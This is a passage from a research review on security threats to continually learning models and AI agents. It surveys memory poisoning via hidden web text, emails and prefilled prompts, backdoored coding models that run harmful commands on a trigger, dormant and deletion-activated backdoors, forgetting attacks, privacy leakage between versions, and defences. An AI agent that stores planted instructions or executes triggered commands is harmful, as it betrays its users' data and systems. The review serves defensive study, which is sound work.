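The Oxford article excludes stored memories because they leave the weights unchanged. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues made a similar argument in May 2026 but include memories, because they also change how a system behaves after release. An experiment in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports including them. In the experiment, a dishonest provider trains a model to hide markers in its otherwise normal answers. An agent built on the model saves some of this text in its memory, and the markers act as a trigger when the agent later retrieves the text.

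The rate of harmful behaviour was below 5% before the agent had built up its memory and around 90% afterwards. The attacker did nothing after release, and the weights stayed the same. A test that starts with an empty memory would therefore miss the danger, even though it examines the same weights. Clearing the memory would probably restore safe behaviour for a while, but the model would keep producing new markers.

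### Poisoned memories in agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Many agents save facts, preferences and records of past work in a memory, and read the relevant ones before a new task. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into this memory.

The general technology press began covering the subject in August 2026, in articles such as TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The source was Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint. Faizan describes a travel assistant that reads a web page whose hidden text names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

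This scenario is invented. Faizan illustrates it with a short program that finds and stores certain phrases, and calls the program a concept, not a full attack. The program contains no language model, so it can't show how often a real assistant would save the false fact. According to TechRadar, the attack has worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's article includes no tests on any of them.

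Better evidence comes from experiments on working agents. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep one memory for all their users and retrieve similar past requests as examples. The attacker, an ordinary user who cannot edit the memory directly, asks questions that lead the agent to save records with faulty reasoning, such as a claim that one patient's data are now filed under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may follow those records and return the second patient's prescription.

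Across agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, the attacker got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack then succeeded 76.8% of the time. Both figures depend on users sharing one memory. With separate memories, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. User feedback also determines which records the agent keeps, so attackers can approve their own. According to a January 2026 paper on medical-records agents, mentioned by TechRadar, these results came from idealised conditions.

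In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker needs no account and sends a single email to someone whose agent reads their inbox. The attacker never sees how the agent responds. The attack counts as successful only if the agent saves a false memory from the email, gives the user no sign that it did, and acts on the memory in a later session. The researchers used a real mail server and mixed the malicious email with harmless ones.

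In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for an attacker who gets one attempt. However, the attacker had practised on a local imitation of such agents, and the targets were test installations rather than people's own accounts.

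Some businesses have already tried something similar on the public. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves.

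These documented attempts do not show how many assistants changed their recommendations. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

### How a poisoned memory compares with a backdoor

A poisoned memory can behave much like a backdoor in the weights. It stays inactive until a relevant input arrives, can affect a task unrelated to the one where the attacker planted it, and keeps working after the attacker has gone. But it usually needs no special trigger. In Faizan's scenario, the victim brings back the false fact by asking an ordinary question about a cancelled flight, without any help from the attacker, whereas in the map company example someone has to put a sticker on a road sign to trigger the backdoor.

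A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model and can affect anyone who uses it, while a poisoned memory affects only one user or the group that shares the memory store.

For a defender, the most useful difference is that people can read and delete memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, lists its saved memories and lets users remove them one at a time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens deleting a memory to correcting a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to perform reliably.

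In practice, deletion depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume that users rarely look. OpenClaw keeps its memory in readable files, but users talk to it through a chat window and would have to search the file system to find them. Other agents keep their memory in databases that people cannot easily read, and any store grows over weeks of use. Old memories also influence the new ones an agent writes, so deleting the original entry may leave its effects behind.

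*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates how an attacker can add a made-up rule to the OpenClaw agent's memory, and describes recovery by restoring an earlier checkpoint. This removes everything saved since the attack, including the useful entries. If the developer has meanwhile trained a new model on the agent's conversations, the false information might also be in the weights, and restoring the checkpoint would not remove it from there.

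### Microsoft's poisoned coding agents

A coding agent can run commands on its user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do more than produce bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could make such agents run an attacker's code. The post's summary describes what such data and checkpoints can do and mentions no victims.

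*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, is clearly a demonstration. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples, publishes it as an improved coding model and has no further control after that. When an agent using the model later reads text containing the trigger during a task, the model issues a harmful command, and the software around it carries the command out. The researchers tested commands that deleted the user's files, leaked what the user typed or let an attacker connect to the computer.

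The researchers attacked two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers then briefly trained them on normal tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a task. The table gives the models' scores on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of work in a computer terminal, and the success rate of the command that leaked what the user typed, in percent.

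| Stage | 4B, test score | 4B, attack success | 9B, test score | 9B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0 | n/a | 40.9 | n/a |
| After poisoning | 24.1 | 94.8 | 35.8 | 84.1 |
| After further training | 35.6 | 96.2 | 36.5 | 83.8 |

After further training, the smaller model did better than the original on this test, which could attract users. But the original never received that training, so the comparison does not show that a backdoored model can outperform a clean model trained equally well. Syros and colleagues conclude that the further training recovers most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, this is true only if one excludes the runs that exceeded the time limit.

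The backdoor survived the further training almost unchanged, as the latent attack and P-Trojan did in earlier experiments. But the attacker carried out this training, which lasted only 12 steps for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one, so the result is weak evidence that the backdoor would survive months of updates by a user.

The attack also needed many poisoned examples. They made up a quarter of the training set that produced the success rates above. When the share was about 8% or less, the attack never worked on unfamiliar software projects. That share corresponds to up to roughly 240 poisoned examples alongside about 2,400 clean ones, which is close to the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a much simpler backdoor. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a threat from dishonest model publishers than from someone who slips a few examples into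 a public dataset.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) demonstrates how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" without poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It also reports that advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

For the map company, both demonstrations concern the moment when it chooses a model to download, not its monthly updates.

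### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he did not describe the vulnerability. Tay posted some of the messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The public record therefore does not establish that hostile messages changed Tay's weights. The offensive behaviour was also visible to everyone, unlike a backdoor.

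Spam filters provide clearer evidence that attackers target systems that learn from their users. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google, describes spammers who reported large numbers of spam emails as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted the filter to accept more spam in general, and Bursztein does not describe a hidden trigger.

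There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed model through sequential weight updates. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because backdoors are hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it. Attackers can also send malicious instructions to someone's AI agent by email or through a button on a website, which takes far less effort than influencing a model's training and waiting to see whether the backdoor survives.

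## What other vulnerabilities are known, and which are barely studied?

An attacker can harm a continual learner without planting a backdoor. A supplier could try to make the map company's classifier forget speed limit signs while it learns from June's photographs. The false-memory attacks by Umer and colleagues also used data from later tasks to damage performance on an earlier one, but only on images with a trigger. Induced forgetting affects every image of the chosen kind, so the attacker doesn't need a trigger such as a sticker on a sign.

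### Making a model forget one task

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, built an attack that damages one earlier task and tries to leave the others alone. The attacker adds faint noise to the images of the newest task. To design the noise, the attacker simulates the company's next update and looks for the noise that maximises

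L_target(θ′) − Σ_k D_k(θ′, θ)

Here θ is the model before the update and θ′ is the model after it. L_target is the loss on the task under attack, and D_k measures how much the model's answers have changed on another old task, k.

Han and colleagues poisoned the last of five tasks in permuted MNIST. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the first task was 90% without an attack, 87% when the fifth task's images contained random noise, and 60% when they contained the attacker's noise. Accuracy on the fifth task stayed at about 96%, and accuracy on the other three fell by at most two percentage points. An attack targeting the second task lowered accuracy on that task from 95% to 56% without reducing accuracy on the first.

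The attack was less precise on Split MNIST. The network had already forgotten much of the first task, scoring 43% on it without an attack and 38% with one. With Synaptic Intelligence, an attack on the first task also lowered accuracy on the fourth task from 97% to 85% and raised it on the third from 30% to 42%. Han and colleagues explain that an attack on one pair of digits inevitably affects the others because different digits share many features.

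If the company has discarded January's photographs, it may not notice the damage, because the classifier's results on June's photographs look normal. Keeping fifty old test images would reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, since the classifier would get about 30 right instead of 45. But a rule against storing suppliers' data might forbid keeping even those fifty images.

The attacker in this study has the training data for every task, including the old data that the company has lost. At the map company, only someone who had supplied photographs from the beginning could have nearly as much of that data.

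### Keeping the labels correct

A supplier who still has January's photographs could send some of them again in June with false labels. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested this attack and a stealthier version, in which the attacker slightly alters new images and leaves their labels correct. The attacker calculates the gradient that the mislabelled old images would produce, then adjusts the new images until their gradient is similar, so a training step on the altered images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the mislabelled ones.

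In the main experiments, the network learned five tasks with generative replay, and the attacker targeted the first task by poisoning the fourth and fifth. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the first task when 3% of the training examples in each of those two tasks were poisoned. Split SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | No attack | False labels | Altered images, model known | Altered images, model unknown |
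|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93 | 22 | 85 | 88 |
| Split MNIST | 87 | 9 | 68 | 66 |
| Split SVHN | 71 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78 | 72 | 76 | 76 |

False labels did far more damage than altered images but were easier to find. Liu and Ditzler used parts of rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 to test several filters that discard unusual examples. On the 0s and 1s of rotated MNIST, with a budget of 5%, one simple filter found 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the altered ones. On Split CIFAR-10, the same filter found 10% of the mislabelled images and 4% of the altered ones. At least with simple images, an attacker therefore has to choose between doing more damage and being harder to detect.

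Attackers who didn't know the model did about as well as those who did. This makes the attack more realistic for a supplier, who would still need examples similar to the old data. On CIFAR-10, the discreet version lowered accuracy by only two points, so it may not be a serious threat for harder images. It was also weak against penalty methods. With elastic weight consolidation on rotated MNIST, none of the attacks had a clear effect when only 1% of the examples were poisoned.

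### Forgetting without the old data

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that removes the need for old data. The attacker has the current model and the next task's data, but doesn't know which penalty method the company uses. The attacker first creates substitutes for the old data by searching for images that the model confidently assigns to each old class. The search favours images that are smooth, like natural photographs, and produce activity similar to the averages recorded in the network. The attacker then adds noise to the next task's images so that training on them raises the model's loss on the substitutes.

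Abbasi and colleagues measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model first learned them. With elastic weight consolidation on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the attack increased forgetting from 5 points to 29. An attacker with the real old data did no better than one who used reconstructions of it.

However, this attack changed each pixel by up to 30% of its range, and accuracy on the new task fell from 68% to 26%. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a "cautious" attacker, who tries to protect accuracy on the new task. With changes limited to 10% of each pixel's range, this attacker increased forgetting by 4 points and reduced accuracy on the new task by nearly 10. In 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, this version of the attack harmed the new task more than it increased forgetting.

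A company would probably notice if it tested the new task on images from a trusted source, but it might not if the test images came from the same poisoned delivery, as in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments on single-task poisoning.

Abbasi and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and attacked at different points in the sequence. Poisoning the tenth task caused 17 points of forgetting, and poisoning the twentieth caused 14, compared with about 2 points without an attack. The attack weakened slightly as the poisoned task became a smaller share of what the model had learned, but poisoning a single late task could still damage many earlier ones.

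These studies mostly concern methods that keep no old examples. Perla et al. (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, attack replay methods, which do keep them. Their attacker poisons the stored examples without using any of the company's own data, and sees only the label the model gives an input, not the model's confidence. They report significant vulnerabilities across a range of replay methods.

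The closest result for large language models comes from Churina and colleagues, who found that false statements during continued pretraining replaced facts that models with up to 7 billion parameters had already learned.

### Damage to tasks that have not arrived

In recent work, Kluss and Bunzel study "learning blockers", which use one task's data to stop a model from learning a later task. An attacker could use May's photographs to make the classifier bad at identifying a new kind of sign that the company plans to add in June. The company would find nothing wrong in May, because the classifier would not have been trained on the new sign yet.

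The experiments used sequences of ten tasks with one class each. The simplest attack labels every image in one task as a class that the model will learn later. On MNIST, with the replay method iCaRL, this lowered accuracy on that class by up to 62 points when the model reached it. On CIFAR-10, the drop reached 40 points with DER (the method that adds a new component for each task, not the replay method of the same name).

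Mislabelling a whole task is hard to hide, so Kluss and Bunzel also tried making small changes to the images of one task to interfere with learning the next. In one version, DER learned the later class as well as before, ER-ACE learned it slightly worse in five of eight cases, and iCaRL learned it more accurately in five of eight. Small changes reduced accuracy to almost zero only when the attacker altered images of the targeted class itself, which is ordinary poisoning of a single task. The evidence that a supplier could secretly block future learning is therefore weak.

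Hu and Duan study repeated attacks. They prove that if an attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no penalty method of the type they study can guarantee that the model will approach the right answer in every case. The defender cannot reliably tell a malicious shift from a genuine change in the data.

A simple average shows why it matters how often an attacker poisons tasks. Suppose each clean task has the value 0, each poisoned task has the value 1, and the model learns the average. If 10 of the first 100 tasks are poisoned, the average is 0.1, but it falls to 0.01 after another 900 clean tasks. If the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten, the average stays at 0.1 however long training continues.

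The proof rules out a general guarantee but does not show that every such attack succeeds. In their experiments, Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisoned ten chosen at random. The model learned more slowly, but its accuracy looked stable and gave no clear sign of an attack. They trained only the last layer, on top of a large pretrained network, which probably limited the damage. A small network trained from scratch on 100 tasks from CIFAR-10 was less stable.

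In their experiments, the replay method iCaRL did better than elastic weight consolidation when the attacker poisoned ten tasks, because its clean stored examples kept the model from drifting too far. But it did worse when the attacker added a limited amount of carefully chosen noise to many tasks.

### Fooling a later version with an earlier one

Evasion does not require access to training, but repeated updates may still help the attacker by leaving old versions of the model in circulation. For example, an attacker could copy April's classifier from a car's computer, use it to design small changes to a road sign, then try the altered sign on cars that run June's version.

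Kim and Lee (2025) tested this in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, using four replay methods on CIFAR-100 and adding ten classes in each of ten stages. They altered images to fool one version of the model, then showed them to the final version. The table gives the percentage of images that the final version classified correctly before the change but misclassified after it. The one-step attack moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while AutoAttack combines four stronger attacks.

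| Method | One-step, made on first version | One-step, made on final version | AutoAttack, made on first version | AutoAttack, made on final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 69.7 | 83.6 | 64.8 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.1 | 80.2 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 83.6 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.2 | 74.5 | 27.3 | 83.5 |

The simple attack worked nearly as well when made on a version nine stages old as when made on the current one. AutoAttack was the strongest against the version it was made on but transferred much less well to other versions, perhaps because it fits its changes more closely to that version. The comparison between old and new versions is inexact because attacks made on the first version used only images from its ten classes, while those made on the final version used images from all hundred.

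Kim and Lee attribute the transfer partly to the similarity between successive versions of a model. They also find that later versions are easier to fool, since the model has to draw finer distinctions as classes accumulate. But GDumb is designed to train a new network on its stored examples at each stage, and the one-step attack transferred to it about as well as to iCaRL. So carrying weights over between stages can't fully explain the transfer, and a company that retrains from scratch may have a similar problem.

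The attacks also often failed to transfer. On Split MNIST, the one-step attack made on the first version fooled the final iCaRL model 77% of the time, but the other three models less than 9% of the time.

Other studies also suggest that updates don't reliably remove the danger. *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning* (Bunzel and Schwarte, 2025) found that altered CIFAR-10 images largely kept fooling a model as it learned new classes. *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2023) found that, in experiments on variants of MNIST, tasks learned long ago were easier to attack than recent ones.

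A model can also forget how to resist an attack. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report that simply fine-tuning a model on a new kind of attack makes it less robust to earlier kinds. Kim and Lee tested three defences adapted to class-incremental learning, and the one-step attack still succeeded almost half the time when it was generated from the model's second-to-last version.

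Less evidence exists for language models. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tests a model on a sequence of six language tasks under five kinds of disturbance, including synonyms and typing errors in up to 10% of words. The paper reports that its training method makes the model more robust, but six tasks is a short sequence compared with years of updates.

### What two versions reveal about the data between them

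Updates can also leak private information. For a simple classifier with two categories, one training step on a single example changes the weights by

w′ − w = η (y − p) x

where x is the input, y its label (0 or 1), p the probability the model gave to label 1, and η the learning rate. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover x, apart from its scale. A real update combines thousands of examples over many steps, which hides each one better but does not necessarily hide it completely.

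*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker may be able to recover information about the data used in an update without access to the model's weights. The attacker sends the same inputs to the model before and after the update and records how the answers change. The attacker then uses a second model, trained on simulated updates, to estimate the new data's labels or reconstruct the new examples from these changes. The experiments compared model versions before and after a single small update.

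Language models raise the same problem for text. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that became much more probable from one version to the next. If one of the map company's drivers included a phone number in a comment, April's model might assign the number an extremely low probability and May's a fairly high one. Either model alone would reveal less to the attacker, since a phrase can be probable just because it is common.

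A longer sequence gives the attacker more pairs of versions to compare, and each comparison narrows down when the information entered the model. Whether later updates hide it again probably depends on how much the model forgets. The reconstructions in *BrainWash* show that a model can retain information an attacker can use about tasks it learned much earlier. However, these reconstructions are images typical of a class, and their success in an attack does not mean that anyone could recognise an individual training photograph in them.

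Comparing versions is easiest in federated learning, where participants routinely exchange changes to the model. *Federated Continual Learning* (Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes can expose sensitive data even though the data never leave a participant's device. *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a malicious participant can infer information about the others from the shared weights alone.

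The main formal protection is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that including or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy, but Gholizade and colleagues note that the protection reduces accuracy and requires more computation.

Replay makes this protection harder to maintain. If each monthly update has an ε of 0.5 and a driver's comment is used in only one, the factor is at most 1.65. If the company stores the comment and trains on it in 12 updates, the basic rule adds the ε values to get 6, and the limit on the factor rises to about 400. More careful calculations give a smaller limit, but repeated use still weakens the guarantee.

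### The order of the data

Because a continual learner forgets, the order of its training data can matter as much as the content. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the current example. Training on three examples with the value 1 and then three with the value 0 leaves the weight at 0.11, while the opposite order leaves it at 0.88.

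Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can exploit the order of examples within a single training run without altering any data. By choosing which clean examples the model sees next, the attacker can slow learning or undo part of it. The attacker can also plant a backdoor by selecting clean examples whose combined gradient resembles that of poisoned ones. Inspecting the data would not reveal the attack, because every example is genuine.

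This attack requires control over the software that feeds data to the model. A supplier has much less control, but can still hold back a delivery or decide which photographs to send first. The insider attack in *Amnesia* requires a level of control between these two, because the insider selects which stored examples a continual learner replays.

Experiments on long task sequences offer only indirect evidence on whether an attacker could do harm by choosing the task order. Kluss and Bunzel replaced the images of one MNIST task with images of a class that would arrive later, and this did the most damage when the poisoned task came first and the targeted class last. But the digits always arrived in ascending order, so the first task was always the digit 0, and the result might reflect the digit and not its position. Kluss and Bunzel say they had no time to test other orders. In *BrainWash*,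 poison in the tenth task did more damage than poison in the twentieth, but the attacker did not choose the order of the tasks. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* reports similar trends for a second order of its six language tasks, but that order was not chosen to cause harm.

### Backdoors that wait for an update

Most research on persistence is about whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker may prefer a backdoor that does nothing until the model is fine-tuned, because then tests of the released model will find no harmful behaviour.

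Yao, Li and colleagues described an early version for image models in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019). (Their attack is unrelated to the latent attack by Guo and colleagues.) The attacker makes the network represent any image with the trigger as if it belonged to a class that the released model cannot yet output. The backdoor is incomplete until a user fine-tunes the model to recognise that class. If the map company had downloaded such a model, the trigger might do nothing for months, then start working when the company added the type of sign the attacker had targeted.

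Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar with language models in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*. Their attacker trains a model to behave normally before a user fine-tunes it and badly afterwards, by simulating that fine-tuning during training. The user then activates the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary data.

Both attacks were designed for one stage of fine-tuning. In a longer sequence, the hidden behaviour would also have to survive every update before the one that activates it. The early updates would have to leave the backdoor loss almost unchanged, and a later one would have to lower it sharply. The attacker may know nothing about any of these updates. The class-based attack is probably easier to time, because the arrival of a new class is a clear signal.

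*BadGCL* comes closest to testing this over a long sequence. In that paper, the backdoor recovered when a later task repeated the first one. But it was active from the start, so its recovery is not evidence that a dormant backdoor would activate.

### Deletion requests

European data-protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. An attacker can abuse this right by contributing two sets of examples, one that poisons the model and another that cancels the effect. To a first approximation, training changes the weights by

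−η (g_poison + g_cover)

where g_poison and g_cover are the gradients of the two sets. If the attacker makes them nearly opposite, the sum is close to zero and the model passes its tests. When the attacker asks the company to delete the covering examples, only −η g_poison remains.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) showed that deleting training examples can activate an attack. When the researchers retrained image classifiers after the deletion, the new models misclassified a chosen image without a trigger. In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) used the same principle to hide a backdoor until a company fulfills its legal duty to delete the examples that suppress it.

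A continual learner complicates the attack. If the company has not kept its old training data, it cannot delete the covering examples and retrain on the poisoned ones. It would need another way to remove the covering examples' influence from the weights, and the result would depend on the method.

With replay, the attack might develop gradually. Suppose the map company's store of drivers' comments contains 20 poisoned comments and 20 that cancel them, and every update makes ten passes over the store. Each update then includes 200 exposures to the poisoned comments and 200 to the canceling ones. Once the canceling comments are deleted, each monthly update still includes 200 exposures to the poisoned ones, with nothing to balance them. The attacker would need both sets to enter the store, which is unlikely if the company saves only a small random sample.

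*Hidden Poison* does not test this kind of accumulation. As related future work, Kluss and Bunzel suggest testing whether methods that make a model unlearn data can remove a poisoned task from a continual learner.

### Several attackers at different times

A model that takes data from many sources for years may meet more than one attacker. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied attackers who cooperate in federated learning. Each one trains the shared model on a different piece of a trigger, and the complete trigger activates the backdoor. The researchers found this attack more persistent and harder to detect than one in which every malicious participant uses the whole trigger. However, the participants trained repeatedly on the same kind of data rather than on a sequence of new tasks.

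Zhong and colleagues split a trigger across a sequence of tasks, but a single plan determined all the poisoning. Hu and Duan's 100-task experiments also involve a single adversary who acts repeatedly.

Considering a single attacker may be enough for a worst-case guarantee. A group that shares its information and follows a common plan can do no more than a single attacker with the group's combined access, so a defence that withstands that attacker also withstands the group.

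Attackers could also poison the same model without knowing about each other. If one supplier teaches the map company's classifier to read a sticker as "stop" in January and another teaches it to read the same sticker as "speed limit" in May, the later backdoor may overwrite the earlier one. If they use different stickers, both backdoors might survive. The company could then find May's poison, restore April's model and believe it had solved the problem, even though that model still contained January's backdoor.

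### Coverage of the known attacks

The experiments on large models cover only a few training stages, while the experiments with long sequences use small models. In the table, "large" means at least one test used a model with a billion or more parameters, and "small" means all tests used smaller models. "No example" means none of the studies discussed so far tested the combination, though others may have.

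| Where the attacker acts | Forgetting or lower accuracy | Wrong answers the attacker wants | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No example | Large, a few later stages | No example |
| Data for a new task | Large, one stage; small, 100 tasks | Large, a few stages; small, 20 tasks | No example |
| Stored examples and replay | Small, four tasks or more | Small, four tasks | No example |
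| Training code or process | No example | Small, 35 tasks | No example |
| Order of the data | Small, one training run | Small, one training run | No example |
| Deletion requests | No example | Small, one deletion | No example |
| Released versions | Not applicable | Small, ten stages (evasion) | Small, one update |

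## What defences work, and where do they fail?

Researchers designed most defences against data poisoning for models that are trained only once. Pawlak and colleagues point out that these defences usually assume poison makes up only a small share of the training data. Many also need access to all of the training data. Both assumptions can fail in continual learning, because one supplier may provide most of the data for a small task, and the company training the model may have discarded the data from earlier tasks.

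Suppose the map company receives 100 photographs labelled "stop" from one supplier and measures a feature that is 0 in clean photographs and 10 in altered ones. A simple filter discards the photographs furthest from the average. If the supplier altered 5 of them, the average is 0.5 and the altered photographs are 9.5 away, so the filter discards them. If the supplier altered 60, the average is 6. The altered photographs are then 4 away and the clean ones 6 away, so the filter discards clean photographs instead. In a pool of 10,000 stop signs from many suppliers, the same 60 would be furthest from the average, and the filter would discard them.

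Missing data also makes repairs harder. Many repairs fine-tune a suspect model on clean examples, but a company that has only new examples may make the model forget its old tasks. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* tests four existing backdoor defences on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with *BadNets* poison in 5% of each task's data. The attack still succeeded between 11% and 70% of the time. With the defence that reduced it to 11%, the model was only 41% accurate, but the same model was just 39% accurate without an attack, so forgetting probably caused most of the damage. Each figure comes from a single run, and with another defence accuracy was 39% without the attack and 74% with it, so the results are too erratic to rank the defences.

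### A task that is mostly poison

The single-task attack by Pawlak and colleagues, which corrupts images without changing their labels, also worked on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Its 200 classes were split into a first task of 100 and five later tasks of 20 each. The network learned the tasks with "learning without forgetting", and the attacker corrupted images in the fourth task. The table gives percentage accuracy after the last task.

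| What the attacker corrupted | Earlier tasks | Fourth task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| All classes, with blur | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
| Half the classes, with blur | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| All classes, with five corruptions | 21.9 | 41.3 | 64.6 | 39.4 |
| Half the classes, with five corruptions | 21.6 | 38.4 | 59.2 | 36.9 |

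Blurring every class did the most damage here, but on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned task had only two classes, blurring one class did more damage than blurring both. Blurring one lowered overall accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%, while blurring both lowered it to 57.8%. A mixture of corruptions did less damage than blur alone, especially when the attacker corrupted every class.

Because the attack uses ordinary image faults, an honest supplier with a badly focused camera could do the same damage by accident, so checking for such tasks would be useful even if nobody attacked the company.

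Strengthening the penalty on forgetting doesn't solve the problem. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty's strength from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-100, the attack reduced accuracy on later tasks by 7.4 percentage points instead of 12.6, because the network learned less from the poisoned data. But the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 points to 7.1.

In one proposed defence, a company saves a copy of the model before training it on each task, then checks whether the training caused an unusually large change in the network. If it did, the company restores the saved copy and skips the task.

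To measure the change, the company runs the new task's images through the network before and after training and compares the average activity in each layer. (The paper describes this as a comparison of weights, but its published algorithm uses activity.) Let d_l be the change in layer l and L the number of layers. The method adds up the changes from layer to layer and measures how steeply the total rises, as an angle β:

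tan β = (d_2 + d_3 + … + d_L) / (L − 1)

The angle is therefore another way of expressing the average change per layer. The company calculates the angle several times for an early task it trusts and uses the largest result as the threshold. It then treats any later task with a larger angle as poisoned.

This threshold detected 80% of poisoned tasks when the attacker had corrupted every class and 60% when the attacker had corrupted half of them, while flagging about 2% of clean tasks. A lower threshold raised the detection rates to 95% and 80%, but flagged 20% of clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 8% poisoned, although the published rates fit 20 poisoned tasks for every 45 clean ones, or about 31%.

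False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 deliveries contain poison, the detector with the higher threshold would catch 6 to 8 of them and also flag about 22 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly three quarters of its alarms would be false. The lower threshold would produce about 198 false alarms. The false alarm rate could be higher in practice, because every clean task in the test contained ten classes from the same dataset. For example, the map company's first delivery of snowy photographs might contain no poison but still change the network enough to be flagged.

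Pawlak and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy after it skips a poisoned task. Restoring the saved weights would undo all the damage to earlier tasks, but the model would never learn the new classes. A supplier who only wanted to keep the company's model from learning a new kind of sign could therefore succeed even if the defence detected the poisoned data.

### Filtering the data and expanding the network

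A detector that looks for large changes could easily miss 20 poisoned photographs among 2,000. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, published in September 2026, presents a method meant for such small amounts of poison. In its experiments, 5% of the training images in every task were poisoned.

The method keeps a large pretrained image network fixed and adds a small component for each task. Before training a component, it splits each class into two clusters, much like activation clustering but based on the fixed network's output. Images that share a trigger tend to resemble one another more than ordinary images of a class do, so the method sets aside the tighter cluster as suspicious. It then trains the component on the remaining images for five passes.

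The method then tries to recover useful images from the suspicious cluster. It uses the existing components to predict a new label for each one. It keeps an image if training on it with that label would change the component in nearly the same direction as training on a typical image of that class. Finally, the method trains the component for one more pass on all the images it has kept.

The paper tests the method against *BadNets*, the latent attack by Guo and colleagues, and CBACL, which makes the network represent triggered images similarly to images from the attacker's class. Each pair in the table gives accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

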